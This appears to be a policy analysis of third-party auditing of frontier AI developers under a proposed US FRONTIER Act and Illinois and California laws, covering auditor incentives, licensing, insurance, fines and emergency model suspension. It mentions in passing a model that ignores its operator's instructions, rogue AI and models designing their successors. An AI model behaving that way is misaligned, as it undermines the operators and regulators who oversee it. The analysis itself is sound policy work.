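- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. These repeat visits are known as back-checks.
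- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones cannot fully explain the improvement.

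Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

### From 473 plants to five developers

Auditors in Gujarat needed the regulator's approval to work, but this licensing did not keep them honest when the plants they audited chose and paid them. This is a serious concern for the FRONTIER Act, which relies heavily on licences.

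However, the trial tested its changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. If the back-checks caused most of the improvement, it might matter less who chooses the IVO. Officials could also order repeat assessments under section 5, but Gujarat's auditors knew that back-checks would happen at random. An IVO that expected a repeat assessment only after a disaster would have less reason to be careful. The small market would make regular back-checks easier, because five developers with two regular reports each would produce only ten reports a year, and officials could repeat a few tests from every one.

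Back-checks work best when there is a right answer. Two teams that measure the same chimney under similar conditions should get similar readings, and two teams that give the same model the same 200 tasks should count a similar number of dangerous answers. But two honest IVOs could easily disagree tenfold about the yearly chance of a pandemic. Back-checks could therefore catch an IVO that misreported its test results, but not one that made slightly generous assumptions in the rest of its risk estimate.

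Random assignment is also much less effective with so few organisations. If there are three IVOs, and one used to advise the developer while another employs several of the developer's former managers, only the third can be assigned. Its staff might still hope to work for the developer one day, which no method of assignment would prevent.

The case against letting AI developers pay their auditors directly remains fairly strong, because they have as much reason as other companies to want a favorable report. The trial cannot show how much more honestly auditors would report if they were assigned by lottery in a market this small.

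### Reputation as discipline

Supporters of the present arrangement can reply that an auditor caught flattering one client would lose the trust of everyone else. This is the central idea of gatekeeper theory, which legal scholars developed for financial markets. A gatekeeper is a private party, such as an auditor, that can hinder a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Because it serves many clients over many years, its reputation is usually worth more than one client's fee.

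Suppose an accounting firm earns $2 million a year from each of 100 clients. If it approves one client's false accounts and a tenth of the others leave when the public finds out, it loses about $20 million a year to protect $2 million, so it would do better to refuse. An IVO with two clients that pay $5 million each has less reason to refuse. Going easy on one protects half its income, and if the truth emerges it can lose only the other half. The other developer might not leave, since it would also benefit from a lenient IVO.

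The theory also assumes that outsiders can tell when a gatekeeper has failed. According to Langenbucher, critics doubt this even for financial markets and point out that a firm can come to value one client's fees more than its wider reputation. She adds difficulties specific to AI. Terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled meaning, so it is hard to say that an auditor got them wrong. New audit firms have little reputation to lose, so it may be rational for them to be "a captured, rather than a strict auditor". Established accounting firms have a reputation at stake but may sell consulting to the companies they audit.

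Reputation also works better when the people who value honest audits can withhold money. Investors may pay less for a company's shares if they distrust its auditor. Langenbucher expects investors and business partners to start asking for AI audits even where no law requires them. Their demand may help with ordinary business risks. But many potential victims of a frontier model neither own shares in its developer nor buy its products, so they can't apply this pressure.

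Lawsuits could put some of the missing pressure on auditors, and some scholars of financial markets favour holding gatekeepers liable for their failures regardless of fault. Langenbucher opposes extending this to AI auditors because the legal standards are still vague, auditors often see only part of a system, and the fear of damages could make them demand far more precautions than the risk justifies.

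Even liability for carelessness is unpredictable. The French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone, had hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to assess whether it met EU requirements. A claimant argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud from invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty under the law at the time to read such records or make unannounced visits, and left liability to national courts. Germany's highest civil court cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent over the same conduct. EU rules now require unannounced visits.

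Langenbucher would rely on rules that apply before anything goes wrong, such as accreditation, strict independence requirements and publication of the auditors' methods so that competitors and officials can find flaws in them. She also wants the client company to have a body, similar to an audit committee, to which auditors can raise concerns without going through the managers they are checking. These measures are sensible, but that body would still be part of the client company.

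### When the licence rule rewards candour

The FRONTIER Act shields IVOs from most lawsuits and instead disciplines them with the threat of losing their licence. Fathom praises the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when an IVO's work "does not hold up in the field". After a model fails, an IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the weakness along with an adequate remedy, and that the developer did not carry out the remedy. Under the US House text, the IVO must also show that the failure was not due to "any deficiency" in its own work.

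| What happened before the model failed | Likely result for the IVO |
|---|---|
| It reported the weakness and an adequate remedy, which the developer ignored | Keeps its licence |
| It reported the weakness, and the developer carried out a remedy that proved too weak | Loses its licence |
| It tested carefully but missed the weakness | Loses its licence |
| It listed the weakness and an adequate remedy among 200 others, and the developer did not get round to it | Probably keeps its licence |

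This is strict liability with a licence at stake instead of damages. An IVO that used the best available tests would still lose its licence over a weakness that nobody could have found. Under the second row, an IVO is safer if the developer ignores its advice than if the developer follows it, because it is harder to show that untried advice fails. IVOs therefore have reason to recommend drastic remedies, such as withdrawing the model, even when a better filter would probably be enough.

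A simple calculation shows when the rule encourages an IVO to speak up. By staying silent about a weakness, the IVO risks its licence. The expected cost is

chance that the weakness is real × chance that it comes to light × value of the licence.

The IVO risks losing its contract with the developer if it reports the weakness. Suppose the contract is worth $5 million and the IVO's licence is worth $20 million in future profits.

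The developer will barely mind if the IVO adds a minor weakness to a long list. Suppose that doing so raises the chance of losing the contract by two percentage points, at an expected cost of $0.1 million. Staying silent has a higher expected cost whenever there is more than a 0.5 per cent chance that the weakness is real and will come to light, so the IVO will report almost everything.

Suppose the IVO suspects that the safeguards are inadequate as a whole. Reporting this raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, at an average cost of $2 million. The IVO thinks it is 60 per cent likely to be right, but if it stays quiet there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone will find out. Silence then costs an average of 0.6 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $1.2 million, which is less than the cost of reporting. If regular back-checks raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, silence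 would cost $6 million and the IVO would do better to report.

The figures are invented, and many IVOs would report a grave danger whatever the consequences for themselves. But it is a problem that the rule works best for trivial weaknesses and worst for serious findings. The main remedy is to make omissions more likely to be discovered. The government could also record how many of an IVO's warnings other assessors confirmed, so that false alarms would count against the IVO as well as omissions. The second-year payments in Gujarat worked roughly like this, since auditors lost money for readings that were too high as well as for those that were too low.

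Smaller penalties would also help. A single missed weakness could lead to extra supervision, with revocation reserved for negligence or dishonesty. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on corrective action but does not allow a milder sanction once the conditions for revocation are met.

### Letting a regulator choose

The most direct way to stop developers from shopping for a lenient IVO is for a regulator to assign each developer an IVO and pay it from a fund to which all developers contribute. The IVO's fees would then no longer depend on the goodwill of the company it examines.

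An official who assigns IVOs could give a severe one to a company the administration dislikes and a lenient one to a company it favors. A public lottery among qualified IVOs would reduce that risk, but it would ignore that one IVO may understand a particular danger much better than another. Under assignment, an IVO that invented better tests would also win no extra clients, so the fund might have to reward good work in some other way.

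A compromise would leave the initial choice to the developer but fix the IVO's term at, say, three years, with no renewal. During that term, the developer could dismiss the IVO only with the Under Secretary's consent. The IVO would have no immediate prospect of another contract with that developer to protect. But each new IVO would need months to learn how the company works, and because there are so few IVOs, they would soon be working for the same developers again.

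Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, doubts that licensing can solve the problem. He argues that a government able to police verifiers well would have much less need to hand the work to them. This goes too far, because repeating a sample of tests takes fewer experts than carrying out all of them, but the office that licenses verifiers would still need some experts. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's many duties, including writing the rules for frameworks, licensing IVOs and reviewing developers' incident reports. The bill allows the office to charge developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of registration.

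### Public auditors for the most sensitive tests

Government scientists could run the tests that are too dangerous to share widely, such as those that use classified information about weapons. They don't compete for the developer's business, and they may know which missing step has prevented terrorists from making a particular weapon. An IVO could then focus on the developer's records, management and other safeguards.

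The EU already does something similar when police, immigration or asylum authorities put certain high-risk AI systems into service. A public market surveillance authority assesses these systems, instead of a notified body chosen by the agencies, as Langenbucher describes. That rule covers the state's own use of AI, so it provides little evidence of how well public officials would test a private company's models.

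Public auditors depend on the government instead of the developer. A minister who wanted a national company to stay ahead of foreign rivals could press the auditors for a quick approval. The government might also be a large customer for the same model. Public laboratories would have to compete for staff with some of the highest-paying employers in the world. These objections are weaker if public scientists run only a short list of tests rather than the whole assessment, especially if they send their results to the IVO and the government at the same time, so that neither can quietly drop a bad one.

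### Putting insurers' money at risk

Weil would replace the IVO with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and insurers would assess them to set the premium. An insurer would lose business if it rated a developer too severely, but would have to pay the claims if it rated a dangerous one too favourably. Insurers could hire the same experts as an IVO and refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a problem.

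Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation that certifies product safety. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty electrical equipment burned down buildings. Manufacturers pay for UL's tests today, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. A rogue AI model, however, could attack a company that has never dealt with its developer.

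Insurers find it hard to price a disaster that has never happened. Weil replies that they covered satellites before there was any history of losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. He answers the complaint that AI changes too fast by saying that policies would last only a year and that a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would lead the insurer to reassess the developer. Both replies are reasonable, but an insurer without data may charge every developer a high price, which would do little to reward the careful ones.

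The largest disasters are a harder problem. Suppose the insurer's policy pays at most $5 billion in the earlier example of a pandemic that does $2 trillion of harm.

| Yearly chance | Expected harm to society | Expected loss to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | $2 billion | $5 million |
| 1 per cent | $20 billion | $50 million |

The insurer would bear one four-hundredth of the expected harm, so the premium would hardly reflect the danger that most worries lawmakers. Weil concedes this. He recommends public oversight of such risks, and would require insurers to disclose their assessments and hold them accountable for false ones. He also suggests that all frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe caused by one of them, as American nuclear operators do, which would give each a reason to watch the others. His best argument is that the same precautions, such as tighter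 security against model theft, often prevent both small and large disasters. This does not apply to a specialised filter against biological weapons, which would prevent few of the losses that insurers expect to pay for.

Weil believes Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to add insurance. The amendment would also have to change the immunity clause, because an insurer that held an IVO licence might cite the clause to avoid paying on its own policy.

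Insurance would probably work better alongside IVOs than in place of them. An insurer has money at stake in moderate losses but no natural reason to tell the government what it learns.

### A profession that does not yet exist

All these schemes need qualified auditors. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, argue in The Korea Times that Illinois has required an audit from "a profession that does not exist". The law requires "demonstrated competence" but creates no licence, registry or board to admit auditors and discipline bad ones. The Malackowskis would benefit from such a profession, but they describe the gap accurately.

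The Malackowskis see two main candidates for auditor. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written set of controls but have to add expertise in frontier models. Evaluation laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and do not usually certify a company's compliance. Many also do research with the developers they would audit. SB 315 forbids a financial interest, which an unpaid research project might not create, so the Malackowskis overstate the rule when they call joint research "the one arrangement the statute forbids".

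An accounting firm could hold the licence as an IVO and hire a laboratory to test the model. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment if it remains responsible for the whole and the subcontractor meets the same rules on conflicts of interest. But if every IVO hired the same two laboratories, they would all miss any dangers those laboratories missed, and competition between IVOs would achieve little.

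California has started to build some of the missing institutions. Its registry should open in 2027, and registered auditors will have to describe their services and procedures and keep their reports for at least ten years. The registry will help clients and officials find auditors, but registration does not involve examining them. The separate scheme under SB 813 is more demanding, since an organisation must show expertise in assessing AI risks before the state designates it as an IVO. Connecticut may approve up to five IVOs under its pilot. These measures do not guarantee that there will be enough qualified people when the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

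A shortage of IVOs makes them more independent of developers but harder for the government to discipline. If only one qualified IVO has room for another client, a developer cannot credibly threaten to replace it, so the IVO can be strict. But if one IVO served three of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would leave all three without a verifier until other IVOs could take them on, so an official might well overlook a poor report. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry, so Congress would know about any shortage.

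## When a report changes what a developer does

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could leave a dangerous weakness in place even after a licensed verifier (IVO) reported it in full and on time. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

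### From a problem to its remedy

An auditor's report removes a danger only if the auditor sees the relevant evidence, finds the problem in it, and reports the problem to someone outside the company, who then gets the developer to fix it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor working under contract can see the evidence for 80 per cent of serious problems. It finds half of the problems it has evidence for and reports 30 per cent of those it finds. Half of its reports lead to a remedy. The chance of a remedy for any one problem is then

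0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6 per cent.

A legal duty that raised the reporting figure from 0.3 to 0.9 would triple the result to 18 per cent. Further improvements in reporting could add very little.

| Situation | Chance of a remedy |
|---|---|
| No reporting duty | 6 per cent |
| Reporting duty (0.9) | 18 per cent |
| Duty, and the auditor reports everything it finds | 20 per cent |
| Duty, and the auditor sees all the evidence | 22.5 per cent |
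| Duty, and the auditor finds 80 per cent of what it could | 29 per cent |
| Duty, and 90 per cent of reports lead to a remedy | 32 per cent |
| Duty, with both of the last two improvements | 52 per cent |

Lawmakers can do little to make auditors better at finding problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that test results may not reveal much about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a system of several. A legislature can, however, give officials more power to act on a report by amending a statute.

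Each figure in the calculation is the chance of one step given the steps before it, so multiplying them is correct even if the steps affect each other. But a law that changes one figure may change the others too. If engineers became more guarded because the auditor had to report, and the auditor found 40 per cent of problems instead of 50, the result would fall from 18 per cent to about 14. The share of problems found would have to fall to about 17 per cent before the duty achieved nothing. If auditors protected themselves by reporting every trivial weakness, and overloaded officials acted on a quarter of reports instead of half, the result would be 9 per cent.

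Conversely, an auditor that expects officials to act has more reason to risk its contract over a serious finding, and a developer that expects the same has more reason to fix the problem early.

The calculation leaves out problems that the developer fixes after a private conversation with its auditor. If the developer fixed a quarter of the problems that the auditor found but didn't report, the chance of a remedy would be 13 per cent without the duty and 19 per cent with it, so the duty would add six percentage points instead of 12. Private fixes may partly explain why auditors of listed companies file few reports.

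### Problems the law never asks about

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out eight factors for effective assessment. It opens with three ways a badly built assessment system could fail. Such a system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

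An auditor that overlooks a cause of risk fails at detection. For example, it might test a model's answers about pathogens but miss that agents running on the same model had access to systems they should never have reached. Better access for the auditor and better tests would help.

An audit has almost no chance of remedying a harm that the law leaves out, however good the auditor is. The Center cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. The FRONTIER Act is also narrow, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes discrimination and most fraud. Broadband Breakfast notes that a September paper Bogen co-wrote raised the same concern about the industry's own proposals and warned of "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from competitors.

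An audit that protects the company fails at the last stage, when someone should act, because a favourable report may reassure officials and customers who would otherwise have asked questions. Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, gives an example from finance in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (Scholl). Before the crash of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant agency if one refused to give the top rating. Investors acted on the ratings, which made the damage worse.

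### Who receives the report

Two Illinois offices receive redacted audit reports, but Latham & Watkins notes that only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, by filing a lawsuit, and that private parties cannot sue under it. The federal bill published by the US House of Representatives divides this work among more people.

| Office | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois emergency management agency | Redacted audit reports | Charge large developers for its running costs |
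| Illinois Attorney General | Redacted audit reports | Sue for fines |
| Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Full IVO reports | Order another assessment, review redactions, write rules |
| US Attorney General | Full IVO reports on request | Sue for fines and injunctions |
| State attorneys general who opt in | IVO reports and referrals | Sue for fines and injunctions |
| Secretary of Commerce | Referrals about imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict a model |

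The Under Secretary is the federal official most likely to understand a report, but cannot sue the developer or suspend its model, so someone else has to agree that a finding is serious. Suppose officials have an 80 per cent chance of understanding the report correctly, an 80 per cent chance of then deciding to act and an 80 per cent chance of the action working. The combined chance is only about 51 per cent, so the 0.5 in the earlier example was not especially pessimistic.

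State attorneys general provide a useful second chance at enforcement because they can sue when the US Attorney General does not. But a federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold, even if the federal government pursued it half-heartedly.

Volume should not be a problem at first, since the Under Secretary would receive only about ten regular reports a year. The harder task is to judge who is right when an IVO says a safeguard fails and the developer's engineers say it works. The bill sets no staff numbers or budget for this. Illinois can at least draw on the fees it charges developers, but money may not be enough to attract experts. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

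In California, developers already report safety incidents and regular summaries of their internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, says the law relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. It argues that early choices, such as how officials sort urgent incident reports from minor ones, will shape how California manages these risks for years. It concludes that the state must strengthen its evaluation and assessment "ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

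The study's list of contributors illustrates how hard it may be to hire people. After working on it, one writer joined the Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI. An audit requirement would spare officials some of the checking, but they would still need people who can tell which of an auditor's findings are urgent.

### Whether officials want to act

Officials may understand a report and still prefer to do nothing. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, addresses this in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, written after a Supreme Court decision that lets presidents dismiss the leaders of independent agencies without cause. He argues that lawmakers should insulate the facts instead of trying to insulate political decisions. Private verifiers would measure the danger, and elected governments would decide how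 to respond.

Scholl calls this insulation fanciful. He points out that vaccines are safe, but that this has not protected them from politics. Freedman does not claim that accurate measurement forces anyone to act, and the FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to suspend a model to a member of the president's cabinet. Freedman's division of labour would still have some effect, because a Secretary who ignored a danger would have to ignore a signed finding that the Under Secretary and participating state attorneys general could also read.

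### Refusing to cooperate and refusing to fix

Under the federal bill, a very large developer could be fined for failing to retain an IVO, refusing access, missing the deadline for a reply or misrepresenting something material in its follow-up report. No fine applies to a developer that meets these duties but declines to carry out the IVO's recommendations.

Suppose an IVO finds the safeguards inadequate and recommends a better filter against biological requests. The developer must reply in writing, but it might truthfully say that it intends to do nothing. The Under Secretary then learns by day 30 that the IVO considers this reply inadequate. The Under Secretary can order another assessment, which would presumably confirm that the filter is still missing. The Attorney General would still have no obvious violation to sue over.

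A developer that falsely promised to install the filter could be in more trouble than one that openly refused, because a material misrepresentation in the follow-up report carries a fine. If a developer made the promise sincerely and later changed its mind, the IVO would have to file a supplemental report, but the developer might still avoid a fine.

Officials could close part of this gap in two ways:

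- A large developer must comply with its own frontier AI framework or face a fine, so the recommended filter would become binding if the framework promised it. The developer usually decides whether to make that promise, though the Under Secretary can set minimum requirements for frameworks. Changing those requirements means publishing a proposed rule and considering comments on it, which can take many months.
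- The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". These words appear in a list of rules about IVOs and probably refer to them, but an ambitious Under Secretary might use them to order developers to make repairs. A court would then have to decide whether the bill allows it, and whether breaking such a rule carries a fine at all.

In Illinois, the auditor's recommendations are also only advice. But the auditor checks for breaches of the law, including failures to follow the framework, and the Attorney General can seek a fine for a breach. The auditor's findings therefore lead more directly to a penalty than an IVO's conclusion that safeguards are inadequate, even though the IVO's conclusion may concern a greater danger.

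### What the fines amount to

Illinois's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, those fines equal 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. A company with revenue of $70 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes and $3 million in about 23.

The first fine is no more than what Brundage and colleagues estimate an audit with moderate assurance would cost, so a developer that cared only about the fine might save money by skipping its first Illinois audit.

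How much the FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million a day hurts depends enormously on the company's size.

| Developer's revenue | Average daily revenue | $1 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million over 36 months, the threshold for the compliance audit | $46,000 | About 2,200 per cent |
| $5 billion over 36 months, the threshold for an IVO | $4.6 million | About 22 per cent |
| $70 billion a year | $192 million | About 0.5 per cent |

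The smallest company in the table would also spend at least $1 billion on AI over the same 36 months, or about $0.9 million a day, so the maximum fine would roughly double its spending. The same fine would add very little to the largest company's spending.

Suppose the $70 billion company's framework requires it to finish certain tests before it releases a model. The tests would take another 60 days, and the company expects the model to earn $30 million a day. If it waits, it gives up $1.8 billion in revenue, though it might recover some of this later. If it releases the model immediately and is fined the maximum every day until the tests end, it pays $60 million. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would deter this company more effectively and be less likely to ruin a small one.

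An injunction may work where the fine does not, because a company that disobeys a court order risks punishment for contempt. But the Attorney General can ask only for an order "ensuring compliance" with the bill. A court could order the developer to finish tests it promised in its framework, but probably not to install a filter that an IVO recommended.

### Suspending a model

The bill's strongest power lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order can cover training and internal use as well as public release, or only certain users and features. It also applies to modified versions of the model and, unless the order provides otherwise, to later models trained substantially on the model's outputs.

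In the earlier example, an IVO that judged the danger imminent had to refer the matter to the Secretary by 4 March. Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order the next day, skipping the usual advance notice because the danger is too urgent, and everyone then takes the full time allowed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 15 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
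| 14 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 19 April | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |

The Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding the hearing and only while the provisional order is in force. On this timetable, that leaves five days to issue it. If the Secretary missed that window, the suspension would end, and a new provisional order would need materially different facts. Officials should therefore decide the hearing well before the provisional order expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding.

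Disobeying the order carries a maximum fine of $10 million a day, which is about 5 per cent of daily revenue for the $70 billion company and more than twice the daily revenue of a company at the $5 billion threshold. Anyone who wilfully breaks the order, or directs others to, could go to prison for up to ten years, and an executive may take that more seriously than any fine on the company.

However, under the bill the Secretary "may" issue an order, so an IVO cannot require one. The bill also bars any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

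The bill also leaves unclear how dangerous a model must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". In an earlier example, a model had a 1 per cent yearly chance of helping to cause a pandemic and failed the bill's test of benefits against risk. Under a literal reading of the definition, that risk is present as soon as people can use the model. But a Secretary or a judge might think that "imminent" requires signs that a catastrophe is actually coming. In that case, no official could order the developer to fix or withdraw a model that failed the test, as long as the developer followed its framework and answered its IVO's letters.

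California may try to fill this gap. On 18 November Governor Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. A binding baseline would also matter for ordinary findings, because an auditor who found safeguards below it would be reporting a breach of the law instead of giving advice.

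None of this is law yet. Wiblin, who strongly supports the plan, reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that new California laws usually take effect the following January, and that an urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner. Wiblin notes that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of seats in both houses.

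The original version of the FRONTIER Act could block part of the plan, because it bars states from placing new obligations on developers for third-party auditing. The plan's emergency shutdown power might survive, because it does not clearly fall within any of the subjects the Act reserves for the federal government.

### Boards, customers, courts and the press

A developer can act on a finding much faster than any government can force it to. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that companies can use evaluations to repeatedly test and fix a model before deciding on a release. The company might add a safeguard, disclose the problem or postpone the model. Directors can insist on such steps without proving that anyone broke a law, but they also answer for the revenue that a delay would cost. They may not see a bad report, because the FRONTIER Act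 requires an IVO to send its report to the developer but not specifically to the board. Executives could instead summarise it for the directors in gentler terms. The drafters could easily add the board as a named recipient.

Outsiders can respond to a bad report by withholding money from the developer. In finance, as Scholl describes, investors, lenders and business partners use audit reports to decide whom to deal with, and their decisions can cost a company far more than a fine. A bank that uses a model to handle payments might cancel its contract after reading that the model ignores its operator's instructions. An insurer could demand the full report before renewing a policy. Governments could also use reports when deciding what to buy. The FRONTIER Act would preserve the states' power to set rules for their own purchases, so a state that could no longer require an audit might still refuse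 to buy from a developer with an unfavourable one.

A warning that the developer ignored could also become evidence in court. Illinois's Act gives victims no right to sue for a breach, but they might sue under other laws, such as negligence law. A report that described the danger in advance would then help show that the developer knew about it. Under California's SB 813, according to Moses, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues over harm, so a developer could use a favourable audit in its defence without being certain to win. Such lawsuits usually begin after the harm, so they protect the public mainly by making the next developer more careful. Public prosecutors can sue without a statutory audit. Wiblin writes that California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks.

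Press coverage can come sooner than a lawsuit, but journalists can use only the information they receive. The federal bill does not require developers to publish supplemental reports, so a customer might keep relying on a favourable January report that is still on the developer's website after the IVO has changed its conclusion in March.

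## Whether a legal duty to report makes an auditor legitimate

EY had legal authority to audit Wirecard, and investors accepted its opinions for about a decade, but the company's collapse showed that they had less reason to do so than they thought. METR and Redwood Research had no legal authority to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Readers still had fairly good reason to accept their findings, because the investigators explained how they had checked the evidence and what was missing from it.

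An auditor has legal authority if a valid law assigns its task, public acceptance if people actually trust it, and justified acceptance if they have good reason to trust it. It can have any one of these without the other two. A legislature can create legal authority by passing a law, but it is much less clear that a law can give people a reason to believe the auditor.

### Why people accept an organisation

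*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy that an organisation can have. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the self-interest of the organisation's audience, moral legitimacy on the audience's approval, and cognitive legitimacy on the audience finding the organisation easy to understand or taking it for granted. A bank that uses an AI model might accept an auditor's report because it helps the bank satisfy its own regulators, while a voter might accept the same report because outside scrutiny seems right.

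Other readers might accept it because they know what an auditor is. Reinecke and Bommel, who study organisations, describe this cognitive legitimacy as a largely unconscious habit of sorting an organisation into a familiar category. The habit could mislead people about AI, because auditors of frontier developers share a name with financial auditors but do not have the same rules or inspectors.

All of Suchman's kinds of legitimacy describe what people accept, whether or not they should. They also come in degrees, although *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy* (Siraz and Claes, 2022) points out that researchers have mostly treated an organisation as either legitimate or not. Degrees matter a good deal here because a reader may have excellent reason to accept a licensed verifier's (IVO's) count of dangerous answers in 200 tasks, but very little reason to accept its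 estimate of the yearly chance of a pandemic.

Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, political scientists who wrote about the European Union, offer a better guide to when acceptance is justified. Scharpf argued that a government can earn legitimacy through participation, when the people it governs have a say, or through results, when it solves their problems. Schmidt added that legitimacy also depends on the quality of the process between participation and results, including whether it is open and whether anyone has to answer for it.

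Results would be the most convincing reason to trust an AI auditor, but they will be slow to arrive, because even a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the auditors had done their job. For now, most of the case for accepting their conclusions has to come from the process.

### How little anyone knows about public trust

There seems to be little good survey evidence on whether the public would trust an outside auditor of a frontier developer, or on whether a legal duty to report would affect that trust. Pollsters usually ask about AI companies and governments. Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and a similar share had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. People might extend both kinds of distrust to an auditor that gets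 its authority from the government and its fee from a company, or they might just as easily trust it more because it is neither the government nor an AI company.

Legislators have tended to assume that audits build trust. A California Assembly analysis of AB 1405, written in April 2025, described third-party audits as a recent way to "sow trust" in AI systems, which was a hope rather than a finding. A simple experiment would be more informative. Researchers could show all participants the same audit findings, but tell half that the auditor had to report to the government and the other half that it worked under a private contract. This would test whether people trust auditors more when they have a duty to report, but not whether they should.

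### From a statute to a reason for trust

The case that a reporting duty makes an auditor legitimate runs as follows:

1. An accountable legislature imposes the duty.
2. The duty makes the auditor answer to the public and not to its client.
3. People can check and contest the auditor's reports.
4. So people have reason to accept its conclusions.

The argument does not yet apply to any auditor in the United States, because Illinois requires the developer rather than the auditor to report, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. It is best read as a case for the bill's IVOs.

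The bill has good democratic credentials. LegiScan lists six sponsors, three from each party, and voters can remove any of them. But Illinois legislators answer to fewer than one American in 25, and most of the people a dangerous model might kill cannot vote in American elections. A pandemic, for example, would reach Kenya and Brazil. This objection is sound, though it applies to every national law about a danger that crosses borders, and a private contract gives outsiders no say at all. People in Kenya or Brazil need another reason to accept an IVO's report, such as evidence that the IVO is usually right.

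A statute sets out an auditor's task in advance, where anyone can read it. Leicht suggests that if Congress fails to act, the White House could phone a developer and ask it to let evaluators in. He calls this objectionable and would prefer a law, but he doubts that companies preparing to go public would risk a fight. Evaluators admitted this way could run the same tests as an IVO, but the public might never learn what the White House had asked for, and another call could end the work.

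It is less clear that the duty makes an auditor accountable to the public. Being accountable to someone means having to explain your actions to them, answer their questions and face consequences. An IVO would be accountable in this way to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who can request its supporting materials and must revoke its licence if it breaks the rules. But the Under Secretary is accountable to voters only through the Secretary of Commerce and the president, and a finding can fail to reach the public at any point in that chain.

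The legislators who imposed the duty would learn little about its results. Under the text published by the US House of Representatives, the Under Secretary must give Congress anonymised totals of critical safety incidents every year, but need not report what IVOs found. Illinois's emergency management agency must produce a similar report on incidents from 2029, which also need not cover the audits. The client also still chooses and pays the auditor.

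Defenders of the duty can reply that public accountability nearly always works through officials. Diners, for example, have reason to rely on a restaurant inspection even though they don't question the inspector personally. The original premise is still too strong, but this reply supports a weaker one, that the duty makes the auditor answer to somebody besides its client. The weaker premise is true of an IVO, and that accountability is valuable.

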